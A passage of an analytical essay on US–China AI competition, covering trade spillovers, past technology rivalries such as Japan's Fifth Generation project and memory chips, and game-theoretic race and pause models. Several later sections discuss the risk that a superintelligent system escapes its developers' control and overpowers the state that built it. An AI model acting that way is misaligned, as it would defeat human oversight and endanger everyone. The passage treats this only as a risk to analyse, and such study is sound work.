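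At the level of research, American and Chinese laboratories use similar technology and make similar products, so both of Bloom and colleagues' effects should be strong. Chinese laboratories publish their weights and many of their methods, which makes the knowledge effect larger for Americans than it would be with a secretive rival. Bessen and Maskin's condition also seems to hold to some extent, since Chinese developers have made improvements of their own, including methods for running models cheaply that American laboratories can use.

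American progress affects China less than trade theory predicts. In the theory, Chinese buyers get better American products at lower prices, but American laboratories refuse Chinese customers and the US government withholds the best chips. China therefore gains mainly from published or copied ideas and from the older hardware it can get.

For most other countries, progress in either industry means cheaper and better models. The exceptions are countries that sell work that AI can do. Samuelson's example of a harmful change was a bank that moved its telephone service from South Dakota to Bombay. An Indian company that answers calls for foreign banks may now lose that work to a language model, whichever country built it.

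### If AI gives the leader much larger returns

The estimated effects of China's earlier growth on other countries are small, but they come from a period when no country spent much of its income on Chinese goods. If AI eventually does a large share of all work, a country without good models of its own might spend 20% of its income on foreign ones, about 15 times the 1.3% in Hsieh and Ossa's data. Effects that work through imports could grow roughly in proportion, from 0.2% to 3%. This calculation is crude, but it shows why the small estimates for goods like toys and furniture may not apply to AI.

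The protection that third countries provide could also fail. Di Giovanni and colleagues found that American incomes were fairly safe because the United States buys from and competes with dozens of countries. Only American and Chinese companies now make models near the frontier, so trade in these models is closer to the two-country case Samuelson analyzed. Training a model is also expensive, while serving one more customer costs little, and Gomory and Baumol expected early leads to last in industries like this. Open weights make a lasting lead less likely because they let others offer the same model without paying to train it.

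Automated research would change Bessen and Maskin's calculation too. If a laboratory's own AI systems raised its chance of finding the next improvement alone from 20% to 70%, it would expect $333 million without imitators, and it would gain from imitation only if imitation raised that chance above 82%. A leader that can do nearly all the research itself learns little from followers and can still lose a good deal to them. It might also keep its best systems for its own businesses instead of selling them, in which case foreigners would gain much less from its progress than in any of these models. As far as outsiders can tell, no laboratory is in that position yet.

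Even if all these effects on income were small, a government that cares about its strength relative to China's could still see it as a loss if China gained far more than anyone else, as it does in di Giovanni and colleagues' balanced scenario.

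## What earlier technology rivalries show

Most estimates of how one country's progress affects another come from trade in ordinary goods, and a government may reasonably suspect that AI is different. Governments have suspected the same of other technologies. In the 1980s, the American and British governments responded to a feared Japanese lead in AI, and American companies lost most of the memory-chip market to Japan. Before 1914, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships while trading heavily with each other. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has drawn a general argument from three industrial revolutions. We know how these rivalries ended, so we can compare what governments assumed with how the industries affected each other.

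### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason. Engineers had distinguished the first four generations by their hardware, starting with vacuum tubes and then transistors. The fifth would use many processors at once and run logic programs, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Osaka is in Japan, that Japan is in Asia, and a rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, the computer would conclude that Osaka is in Asia. MITI hoped this approach would lead to machines that could translate between languages. The project cost more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

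Much of the American alarm came from the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, whose book on the project, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), came out in 1983. It begins with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and the idea that knowledge is power. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded his work for years, as one of the institutions that could respond.

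DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. They still used the Japanese threat to seek money for the Strategic Computing Initiative. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. When he asked Congress for $50 million for the first year, a senior committee staff member suggested a much larger sum. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, on top of its usual computer research.

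The spending had other causes besides Japan. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the programme, opens with recent technical advances and critical problems in defence. Roland and Shiman also point to President Reagan's military build-up and to researchers' belief that several fields were ready for rapid progress. Some of the money would probably have come without MITI's project. The episode differs from the self-fulfilling race that Rendall and colleagues describe, because the officials who ran the American programme didn't believe the story they told Congress.

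American companies formed their own research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in January 1983. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of almost $70 million, and Congress had cut the antitrust liability of such ventures to a third of the normal level. Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, but the British government instead set up the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to do research together. The programme cost about £350 million, of which the government paid roughly £200 million.

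None of these programmes produced a thinking machine. MITI's researchers built working parallel computers, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialised ones. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. DARPA had hoped to build a general reasoning system out of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but its researchers never got the pieces to work together. DARPA also cancelled its driverless vehicle. Its speech research did better, and by late 1989 a program called Sphinx could recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words with 94% accuracy. Alvey didn't save ICL, Britain's largest computer maker, and the Japanese company Fujitsu bought a controlling stake in it in 1990.

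Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. They credit many programmes and companies, and note that even some of the initiative's supporters thought Japan was already on the wrong track before the United States responded. DARPA commissioned their history but then withdrew its funding, so their judgment is not an official defence and carries some weight.

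The two AI industries barely affected each other, since neither sold much. Japan's project affected American researchers mainly by increasing their budget. The two countries competed hard to build machine intelligence, though neither knew how. Both governments made much the same bet, that logic and hand-written rules would lead to it. The approach behind today's models, which loosely imitates networks of neurons, influenced DARPA's programme in the late 1980s but lost its prominence before the programme ended.

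### American and Japanese memory chips

Intel sold the first successful dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chip, which holds the data a computer is working on, in 1970. American companies dominated the early DRAM market, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies had roughly three-quarters of it, and Intel had stopped making DRAMs. American and Japanese DRAMs were close substitutes because a computer maker could use one company's chips in place of another's. For American computer makers, however, cheap Japanese memory was a complement to their own products.

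American officials and industry groups called DRAMs a "technology driver", meaning that companies that made them learned how to make other chips more cheaply. Besides lost sales, they worried that a country that lost the memory business might lose the rest of its chip industry too, and that its armed forces would then depend on foreign suppliers.

In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips below cost, and foreign companies were to get a larger share of the Japanese market. The US government imposed tariffs on some Japanese goods the next year because it thought Japan was not complying. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimate that the agreement affected two generations of DRAM about as much as a 25% increase in Japanese producers' costs would have. It had much less effect on the newest generation, which was just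 entering production.

Higher memory prices helped the remaining American DRAM makers but hurt American computer makers. Roland and Shiman describe how supercomputer companies such as Cray, which by then relied entirely on Japanese suppliers for DRAMs, suffered when Japanese production cuts and American tariffs raised the price. Restricting Chinese models would similarly protect American model developers at the expense of American application firms.

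The government also helped pay for SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987. The government contributed about $100 million a year, which the members matched. Irwin and Klenow (1996) found that membership led companies to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that they avoided repeating one another's work. This saving does little to justify public funding, since companies that save money by sharing research should be willing to fund it themselves. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop taking federal money by the 1997 fiscal year.

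### What chipmakers learned from foreigners

The idea of a technology driver depends on learning by doing, the fall in costs that comes with experience. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90% may be faulty, but after enough practice the share can fall below 10%. Suppose a silicon wafer holds 100 chips and costs $500 to process. Each good chip costs $50 if only 10 work, but about $5.60 if 90 do.

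Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, using quarterly figures for each company. They found that a company's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. They counted other companies' output as part of that experience, but gave it less weight. With their average estimates, the formula is

experience = own output + 0.28 × output of other domestic companies + 0.32 × output of foreign companies.

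If a company has made 10 million chips, its domestic competitors 20 million and foreign companies 40 million, its experience is equivalent to making 10 + 5.6 + 12.8, or 28.4 million chips itself. The company learns more than three times as much from each chip it makes as from each chip made by another company, but in this example nearly two-thirds of its experience comes from other companies because they make so many more chips.

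Irwin and Klenow's data show no clear difference between how much chipmakers learned from foreign producers and how much they learned from domestic ones. This contradicts a common American complaint that Japanese companies learned from Americans but kept their own knowledge at home. A government that subsidises its chipmakers to speed up their learning therefore also speeds up the learning of their foreign rivals. Irwin and Klenow conclude that this sort of learning gives no clear reason to favour domestic firms.

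Irwin and Klenow also found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster in general. Finan and Amundsen had estimated in 1986 that, for one type of DRAM, the share of working chips reached 39% in Japan by 1982, compared with 26% in the United States, and they attributed the gap to faster Japanese learning. But in Irwin and Klenow's data, Japanese and other companies learned at statistically indistinguishable rates in seven of the eight product series. Japanese companies didn't have lower initial costs either, so Japan's success must have had some other explanation, such as heavier investment.

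Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven companies entered the market for 64K chips with no experience of making DRAMs, while five experienced ones left. A company or country that lost one generation could therefore still win the next. Irwin and Klenow didn't test whether making memory helped companies to make processors, so their results don't settle whether DRAMs were a technology driver for the wider chip industry.

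Their estimates also depend on an assumption about how much demand responds to price, which they needed to infer learning from falling prices. Different assumptions moved the average weight on other companies' output from about 0.2 to nearly 0.4, but domestic and foreign output still had similar weights. The data can't show how the knowledge passed between companies. If companies got it by hiring engineers or forming joint ventures, they may have paid for much of it.

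Neither the United States nor Japan kept its lead in memory chips. Of the 32 companies that sold DRAM memory chips on the open market between 1974 and 1992, 16 were American and ten Japanese. Samsung and other South Korean companies later overtook nearly all of them. Most American chip companies concentrated on processors and design, and the rise of TSMC let many of them do without their own factories. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron, the main American survivor, bought it. Japanese companies remained strong in chipmaking materials and machines.

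American and Japanese companies that once sold the same product now mostly supply each other. This is encouraging for people who expect the United States and China to divide the work in AI, but the shift came after years of lost sales and factory closures. Both countries also lost market share to a third country, which suggests that an American government concerned only with China may overlook other rivals.

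### Britain and Germany before 1914

Before the First World War, Britain was Germany's largest export market. German steel, machinery and chemicals competed with British products, and the popular 1896 book *Made in Germany* warned British readers of an invasion of German goods. But British textile factories also depended on German dyes, so the two economies both competed with and complemented each other, as the American and Chinese AI industries do today.

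From 1898 Germany built a large battle fleet, and Britain built more ships in reply. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that it reduced the value of all of them. Britain had the most of these older ships, so its breakthrough gave Germany a chance to catch up. But by 1914 Britain had 29 of the new capital ships to Germany's 17, by a common count. Germany had shifted its priority to the army in 1912, so Britain had largely won the naval race before the war began.

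Trade may have encouraged the arms build-up. In *Free trade and war*, the economist Branko Milanovic discusses the historian Avner Offer's argument that specialisation created a need for military power. Britain concentrated on manufacturing and bought about four-fifths of its wheat abroad, so it needed a navy to protect its food supply. Germany also came to depend on imports, and between 1905 and 1914 British planners considered blockading North German, Belgian and Dutch ports and landing troops in northern Germany.

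Many people had expected trade to prevent such a war by making it too expensive. Realists in international relations argue that dependence on trade can instead lead to war, because a state that relies on foreign supplies is vulnerable and may fight to secure them. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay, says that considerable evidence supports both views. It describes how the political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War*. In his theory, dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue, and conflict when they expect to lose it.

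A simplified version of his reasoning fits in one formula. Let *B* be the benefit of continued trade, *C* the cost of being cut off after the economy has come to depend on it, and *p* the probability that trade continues. Then

expected value of trade = p × B − (1 − p) × C.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 60, and a country's leaders value a war at −40. If they put *p* at 80%, trade is worth 68. At 20% it is worth −28, which is still better than war. If the country depends twice as much on trade, *B* is 200 and *C* is 120. At 80% trade is then worth 136, which makes peace even more attractive. At 20% it is worth −56, so the leaders prefer war. Greater dependence can therefore make either peace or war more attractive, and we can't predict which from the amount of current trade.

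Copeland applies this to Germany, whose leaders feared that rival empires would shut it out of markets and raw materials. A reviewer in H-Diplo's roundtable on the book finds it sensible to emphasise worries about future access, but has doubts about Copeland's theory and how he tested it. One difficulty is that the older argument was already about the future, since a government that expects war to end its trade is thinking about sales it hasn't made yet. Copeland mainly adds the possibility that trade will end even without a war.

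Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the First World War does not show a failure of economic interdependence. They argue that the closely connected powers of western Europe generally settled their crises without bloodshed. Germany and France, for instance, had serious confrontations over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 but did not go to war. The eastern powers traded less with one another, and their crises regularly turned violent. The First World War began with one of these eastern crises, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

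Alliances then drew in the other powers. The western powers wanted their promises to their eastern partners to be believable, so they let those partners make more of the decisions. This gave control to the states with the least to lose economically from fighting. Gartzke and Lupu think Europe might have avoided a great war if globalisation had reached the east, or if the western powers had been less committed there.

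Their account explains the start of the war better than its spread. Germany, one of the most integrated economies in Europe, promised to support Austria-Hungary and then invaded Belgium. If its leaders had valued their trade with Britain as much as the theory implies, they would have had good reason not to do either. Copeland can explain their choice if they already expected to lose access to markets. Both accounts could be partly right if a local crisis started the war and pessimism about trade made German leaders readier to join it.

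War also doesn't necessarily end trade. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that governments may keep selling products to an enemy if it can't turn the gains into military power soon enough to affect the fighting. If leaders expect some trade to survive a war, the fear of losing it will deter them less. Governments might cut off some AI services and keep selling others, since a tool for cyberattacks would help an army much sooner than one for planning factories.

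### Leadership through wide use

Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about how technological revolutions change which country leads the world economy. Ding thinks a country gets ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, faster than its rivals, while the usual view is that it does so by dominating the most important new industries. The table gives Ding's three historical cases, as the political scientist Daniel Drezner and four other reviewers describe them in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

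| Industrial revolution | What spread widely | Who spread it best | Where a rival looked strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mechanised production | Britain | No single rival stands out |
| Second | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States | Germany, in chemicals |
| Third | Computers | United States | Japan, in consumer electronics |

Ding attributes this to the many ordinary engineers that some countries train to adapt a technology to new uses. In the first revolution, British workers attended evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the third, American universities taught computer science to large numbers of students. Germany had brilliant chemists, but American companies applied basic chemical processes across more industries, so a German discovery could raise productivity at least as much in America as in Germany.

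Japan is the most useful case, because it should have overtaken the United States if dominating leading industries were enough. Computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan stagnated. Ding also uses statistics from a larger group of countries to test whether those with stronger training in software engineering adopted computers more widely, which makes his case less dependent on three famous examples.

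David Kang, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, thinks Japan had little chance of catching up in any case. He puts its population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the American output per person to match the size of the American economy. China's population is four times America's, so it needs only a quarter of the American output per person to match it. Kang also blames the Japanese government's failure to reform the economy.

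Ding replies that economic power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan was a serious challenger. He says its population was about half of America's. In the early 1990s, its output per person reached around 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. But these figures can't use the same measure, because a country with half the people and 85% of the output per person has an economy about 43% as large. The 71% figure reflects the very high value of the yen at the time, so Japan was further from overtaking the United States than that figure suggests. Kang's objection still holds, although he overstates the difference in population. Slow adoption of computers may explain why Japan's productivity fell behind, but size alone could explain why its total output never caught up.

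Drezner accepts that earlier writers paid too little attention to the spread of technology, but doubts that governments can use the theory. Governments often can't tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and the benefits may take decades to appear. Ding answers that patents can help. One method counts how many technical fields use a new technology's vocabulary in their patents. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask which kinds of training institution work best, so that researchers don't call a country's institutions effective just because its technology spread.

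If Ding is right, cheap Chinese models may strengthen the American economy by letting more companies use AI, even when they take business from American laboratories. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and criticises American officials for concentrating on keeping inventions from leaking out. He particularly objects to turning away Chinese students, who add to the number of American AI engineers. According to *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, ChinaTalk's interview with him, China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. Microsoft's estimate that a larger share of Americans than Chinese use AI fits this view, though it doesn't measure how far businesses such as factories have reorganised their work around AI.

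### How much four cases can tell us

These cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. Japan's computer project, its memory chips and Ding's third revolution all come from roughly the same contest between the same two countries. Whatever held Japan back after 1990, whether its banks, its ageing population or its slow adoption of computers, affected all three. The cases are also famous, and rivalries that quietly faded or that nobody noticed were less likely to be included.

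It is easy to find a rule that fits four cases by luck. If a false rule has a 50% chance of fitting each case, it has a 1 in 16 chance of fitting all four. Someone who tries ten unrelated false rules then has a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits all four. There are many theories about trade, technology and power, so a perfect fit is weak evidence.

Past cases are more useful for ruling out claims than for proving them. The Fifth Generation project shows that a government's ambitious plan isn't proof that its industry will succeed. The history of memory chips shows that a country can lose an industry it thought essential and still lead in related ones. The outbreak of war in 1914 shows that heavy trade doesn't guarantee peace, whatever caused the war.

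Unlike Japan's Fifth Generation project, China's AI industry already has products that many foreigners use. Sceptics can't dismiss Chinese AI the way Kahn and Cooper privately dismissed Japan's plans, because American companies have tested Chinese models and switched to some of them. Private companies also pay for much more of the work now, so the race could continue even if governments lost interest.

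The memory-chip dispute was between allies. Japan relied on American military protection, which helped Washington obtain the 1986 agreement and made dependence on Japanese chips less frightening. Washington has neither advantage with China. Knowledge also spreads faster in AI. A DRAM maker could learn much from its rivals and still need years of practice in its own factory, whereas a company can download a rival's open-weight model in hours. Losing a generation of models may therefore do even less lasting harm than losing a generation of memory chips, at least while developers keep publishing their weights.

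In *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war today*, Gartzke and Lupu (2014) say their comparison holds only if trade and war are related now as they were then. Nuclear weapons are one reason to doubt this, because they make a war between great powers far more damaging than the loss of any trade. Taiwan, the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, is also unlike the Balkans because it trades heavily with both countries and makes the chips their AI industries have relied on. Copeland's theory is more worrying here, since repeated changes to chip controls give Chinese leaders little reason to expect secure access to chips.

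Ding's theory explains leadership by the number of engineers who can put a technology to use, but AI may weaken that explanation because it can do some of the engineers' work. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that it speeds up its own adoption. If it does, a country with few engineers could catch up by buying or downloading the skills it lacks, and the advantage might shift to whoever has the most computing power. For now, companies still need people to fit AI into their work, which favours Ding's explanation.

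## How the assumption of rivalry changes models of an AI race

There have been too few historical rivalries to show how much of the danger in a technology race comes from hostility between the racers. In a formal model, researchers can vary the hostility and hold everything else fixed, but the results depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet. Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

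### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

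A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The other important number, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, doing so seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest if its level of precaution is just over half a point lower.

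Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and both have chosen the same safety level, *s*. One considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, the probability that the two capabilities are close enough for the change to matter. A winner expects *s* and a loser expects s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The expected gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ.
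- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(2e),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues' general result for *n* teams is s = μ/(en), which is the same when *n* is 2.

With μ at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 75% if enmity is 1, 50% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 0.25. At an enmity of 1, each team has an expected payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety. Neither chooses it, because if both did, each could improve its own chance of winning by being slightly less careful.

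Armstrong and colleagues also solve two versions of the model in which the teams know more. The table shows what their formulas give for two teams when μ is 0.5.

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own strength, or their rivals' as well, than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, but much less when each team knows only its own strength.

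American and Chinese laboratories probably belong between the last two columns. Each knows its own models well and can test any model a rival has released, but American laboratories in particular keep their newest systems private for a while. Better relations could therefore do less than the fall from 75% to zero suggests.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. With five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the risk is 90% at an enmity of 1 and reaches zero only when enmity is 0.1 or less. If the competitors are companies rather than countries, much of the danger might remain even if relations between the US and China improved, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other.

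### How trade could make the race safer or more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss trade between the racers, but it would enter their model through the loser's payoff. If two countries' AI industries are complements, the country that loses the race still gets cheaper products, new customers and useful research from the winner. This raises the loser's payoff, which lowers *e* and leads both sides to take more care.

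The same dealings can also make the two sides more alike in capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, but sharing discoveries probably also narrows the spread of capability, μ, which makes a small cut in safety more likely to decide the race. Suppose trade and open research halve enmity from 1 to 0.5 but also halve μ from 0.5 to 0.25. In the simplest version of the model, *s* = 0.25/(2 × 0.5) = 0.25, and the risk is still 75%. If μ falls only to 0.4, the risk drops to 60%.

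Halving both numbers also leaves the risk unchanged if both teams know both capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk rises from 83% to 89%. So complementary industries don't automatically make a race safer, even if they make the two countries friendlier.

What the countries trade probably matters. Selling advanced chips to a follower, or publishing a leading model's weights, gives the follower a share of the benefits even if it loses, but also helps it catch up. Trade in ordinary factory robots or batteries can give each country a stake in the other's success without doing much to narrow the gap between their best models. This is only an inference from a simple model, and Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology itself largely determines μ. They also assume that the race ends with one decisive winner, which many people doubt.

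### When a state counts its rival's gains

The model represents enmity only as a number. One explanation for enmity in international relations theory is that states may care about both their own gains and their relative gains, meaning how much more or less they get than a rival.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states can turn down deals that would benefit both sides because a partner that gains more might later use its advantage as a threat. He modeled this worry by subtracting *k* times the partner's advantage from the state's own payoff, where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to gaps between the two payoffs.

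Suppose two governments can each race or hold back, and that one of them receives the following payoffs. The other's payoffs mirror them.

| This government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Like the two mistrustful governments in the earlier example, each hunter does best by doing what they expect the other to do.

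Suppose each government's payoff also includes *k* times its lead over its rival. When both make the same choice, neither leads, so each still gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Without the added term, a lone racer gets 3 and its rival gets 1. That is a lead of 2, so the racer's payoff becomes 3 + 2*k* and its rival's becomes 1 − 2*k*. If *k* is above 0.5, a lone racer gets more than 4, and racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 2 although both would have preferred 4.

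Even when *k* is below 0.5, concern about relative gains makes holding back harder. A government should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least 0.5 + *k*. It needs to be 50% sure when *k* is zero and 75% sure when *k* is 0.25. As *k* approaches 0.5, it needs to be almost certain, and governments are rarely that sure about one another.

Trade can offset this. If holding back together also preserves trade worth 1 to each side, both get 5, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when *k* is above 1. But if the trade is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China, the United States gets 5 and China gets 7, so the United States values the outcome at 5 − 2*k*. It then prefers racing alone whenever *k* is above 0.5, the same threshold as without trade. A profitable trade can therefore give a government that worries about gaps no extra reason to cooperate.

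Two replies to Grieco from 1991 explain why *k* may be small. Duncan Snidal showed that concern about relative gains matters less as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a good deal with one rival may fall behind the others that accept it. This argument applies less to frontier models, which only two countries make, than to clothing or cars. Robert Powell argued that states care about relative gains when a rival could use them to fight successfully. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, a state can let its rival gain more. On his account, *k* should be high for an AI system that might disable another country's nuclear forces and close to zero for one that answers bank customers' questions.

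The two models can be combined. Suppose the loser of a safe race still gets 80% as much as the winner. A state that cares only about its own gains has an enmity of 0.2, and with μ at 0.5 the risk in the simplest version of the race is zero. If *k* is 1, the state values winning at 1.2 and losing at 0.6. Losing is then worth half as much as winning, so enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. An economist and a general could therefore agree on how the rival's success would affect national income and still disagree about how dangerous the race is.

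### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026) that the AI competition is a stag hunt. In their view, competitors in a race want something that only one can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are different because a company can refuse to serve foreign customers, as OpenAI did with users in China, and one person's use of a downloaded model doesn't stop anyone else from using it. For Babic and Wong, the stag, or the reward for cooperating, is partly commercial development that benefits both countries and partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates a threat.

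Babic and Wong's conclusion may be right, but this argument doesn't establish it. Whether a game is a stag hunt depends on its payoffs, and a government can value a good more if its rival lacks it, even if many people can use the good at once. Two armies can run the same targeting software, but each would prefer to be the only one with it. Babic and Wong's distinction works well for customer service but much less well for a decisive military lead, which two rivals can't both have.

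*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. These assumptions usually support racing, but the paper argues that they also make it extremely dangerous. A rival may attack before the project is finished, as Hendrycks and colleagues also warn. A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The few people who controlled such a system could also use it to take power at home.

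If Katzke and Futerman's payoff table is read in the way that fits their text, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to cooperate, which is why they think checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. With *k* at 0.5, the required probability rises only to 22%, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if *k* is above 4.

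The result depends almost entirely on the 10, which is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. It assumes that governments see the dangers of racing as Katzke and Futerman do. The danger to democracy may be an especially weak deterrent, because the leaders who decide whether to race might themselves gain power from winning.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that would race despite the dangers. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build the technology if it abstains, which it considers as bad as losing control, so racing looks less risky. If the government thought the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would abstain. A mistaken estimate of Chinese intentions could therefore determine whether it races, even if everyone agreed about the technology.

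In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety, which also help show what an agreement would have to change. Four of them correspond to the four numbers in the stag hunt table: a larger shared gain from cooperation, a smaller loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a smaller advantage for anyone who defects alone, and a larger shared loss if everyone defects. The fifth is trust. Complementary industries mainly add to the shared gain. The threat to sabotage a rival's project, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe, would instead reduce the advantage of racing alone, so it could work between states that have no trade to lose. It could also start a war if one side misjudged the other's project. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end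 in war.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

In a stag hunt, a government that is confident the other will hold back has no reason to cheat, so the main practical problem is giving each government that confidence. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control treaties are so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they learn things that would help their own side in a war. A state may prefer an expensive arms race to that exposure.

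Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that treaties are hardest to check when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and when both armies and businesses use it widely. AI in general fits that description closely. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be different, because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and because no economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet.

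This distinction looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The companies most likely to build such a system train larger models partly to sell them to ordinary customers, so a large data centre is poor evidence of a secret project. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites. More commerce in AI may make the problem worse, because the more a country's businesses depend on the leading models, the more an inspector would have to check and the more a limit on training would cost.

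### A model of a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model to a choice governments might face between racing to develop superintelligence and pausing its development. It adds the possibilities that a disaster is much worse than losing to a rival and that one country starts ahead.

A safe winner again gets 1, and a safe loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* has the same role as enmity, but Roussel and colleagues define it to reflect both the benefits that spill over to the loser and how quickly a win would become military power. *C* is the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe win. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing this loss, while a country that pauses and still wins has no chance of causing it.

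Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable countries, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

| Winner's advantage | A pause by both can last if *C* is at least | Pausing is best even if the rival races if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything, a joint pause can last only if both countries think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, this ratio falls by half. Between the two thresholds in each row, the countries are in a stag hunt, and whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other.

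A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose *W* is 1 and one country would win 90% of the time if both followed the same policy. The leader would pause once *C* reached about 1, even if the follower raced. The follower would join a pause only if *C* were at least 3.7, because the leader's pause is the follower's best chance to get ahead. If the leader could credibly promise to share the benefits, reducing *W* to 0.7, the follower's threshold would fall to 2.3. This somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China part of the gains.

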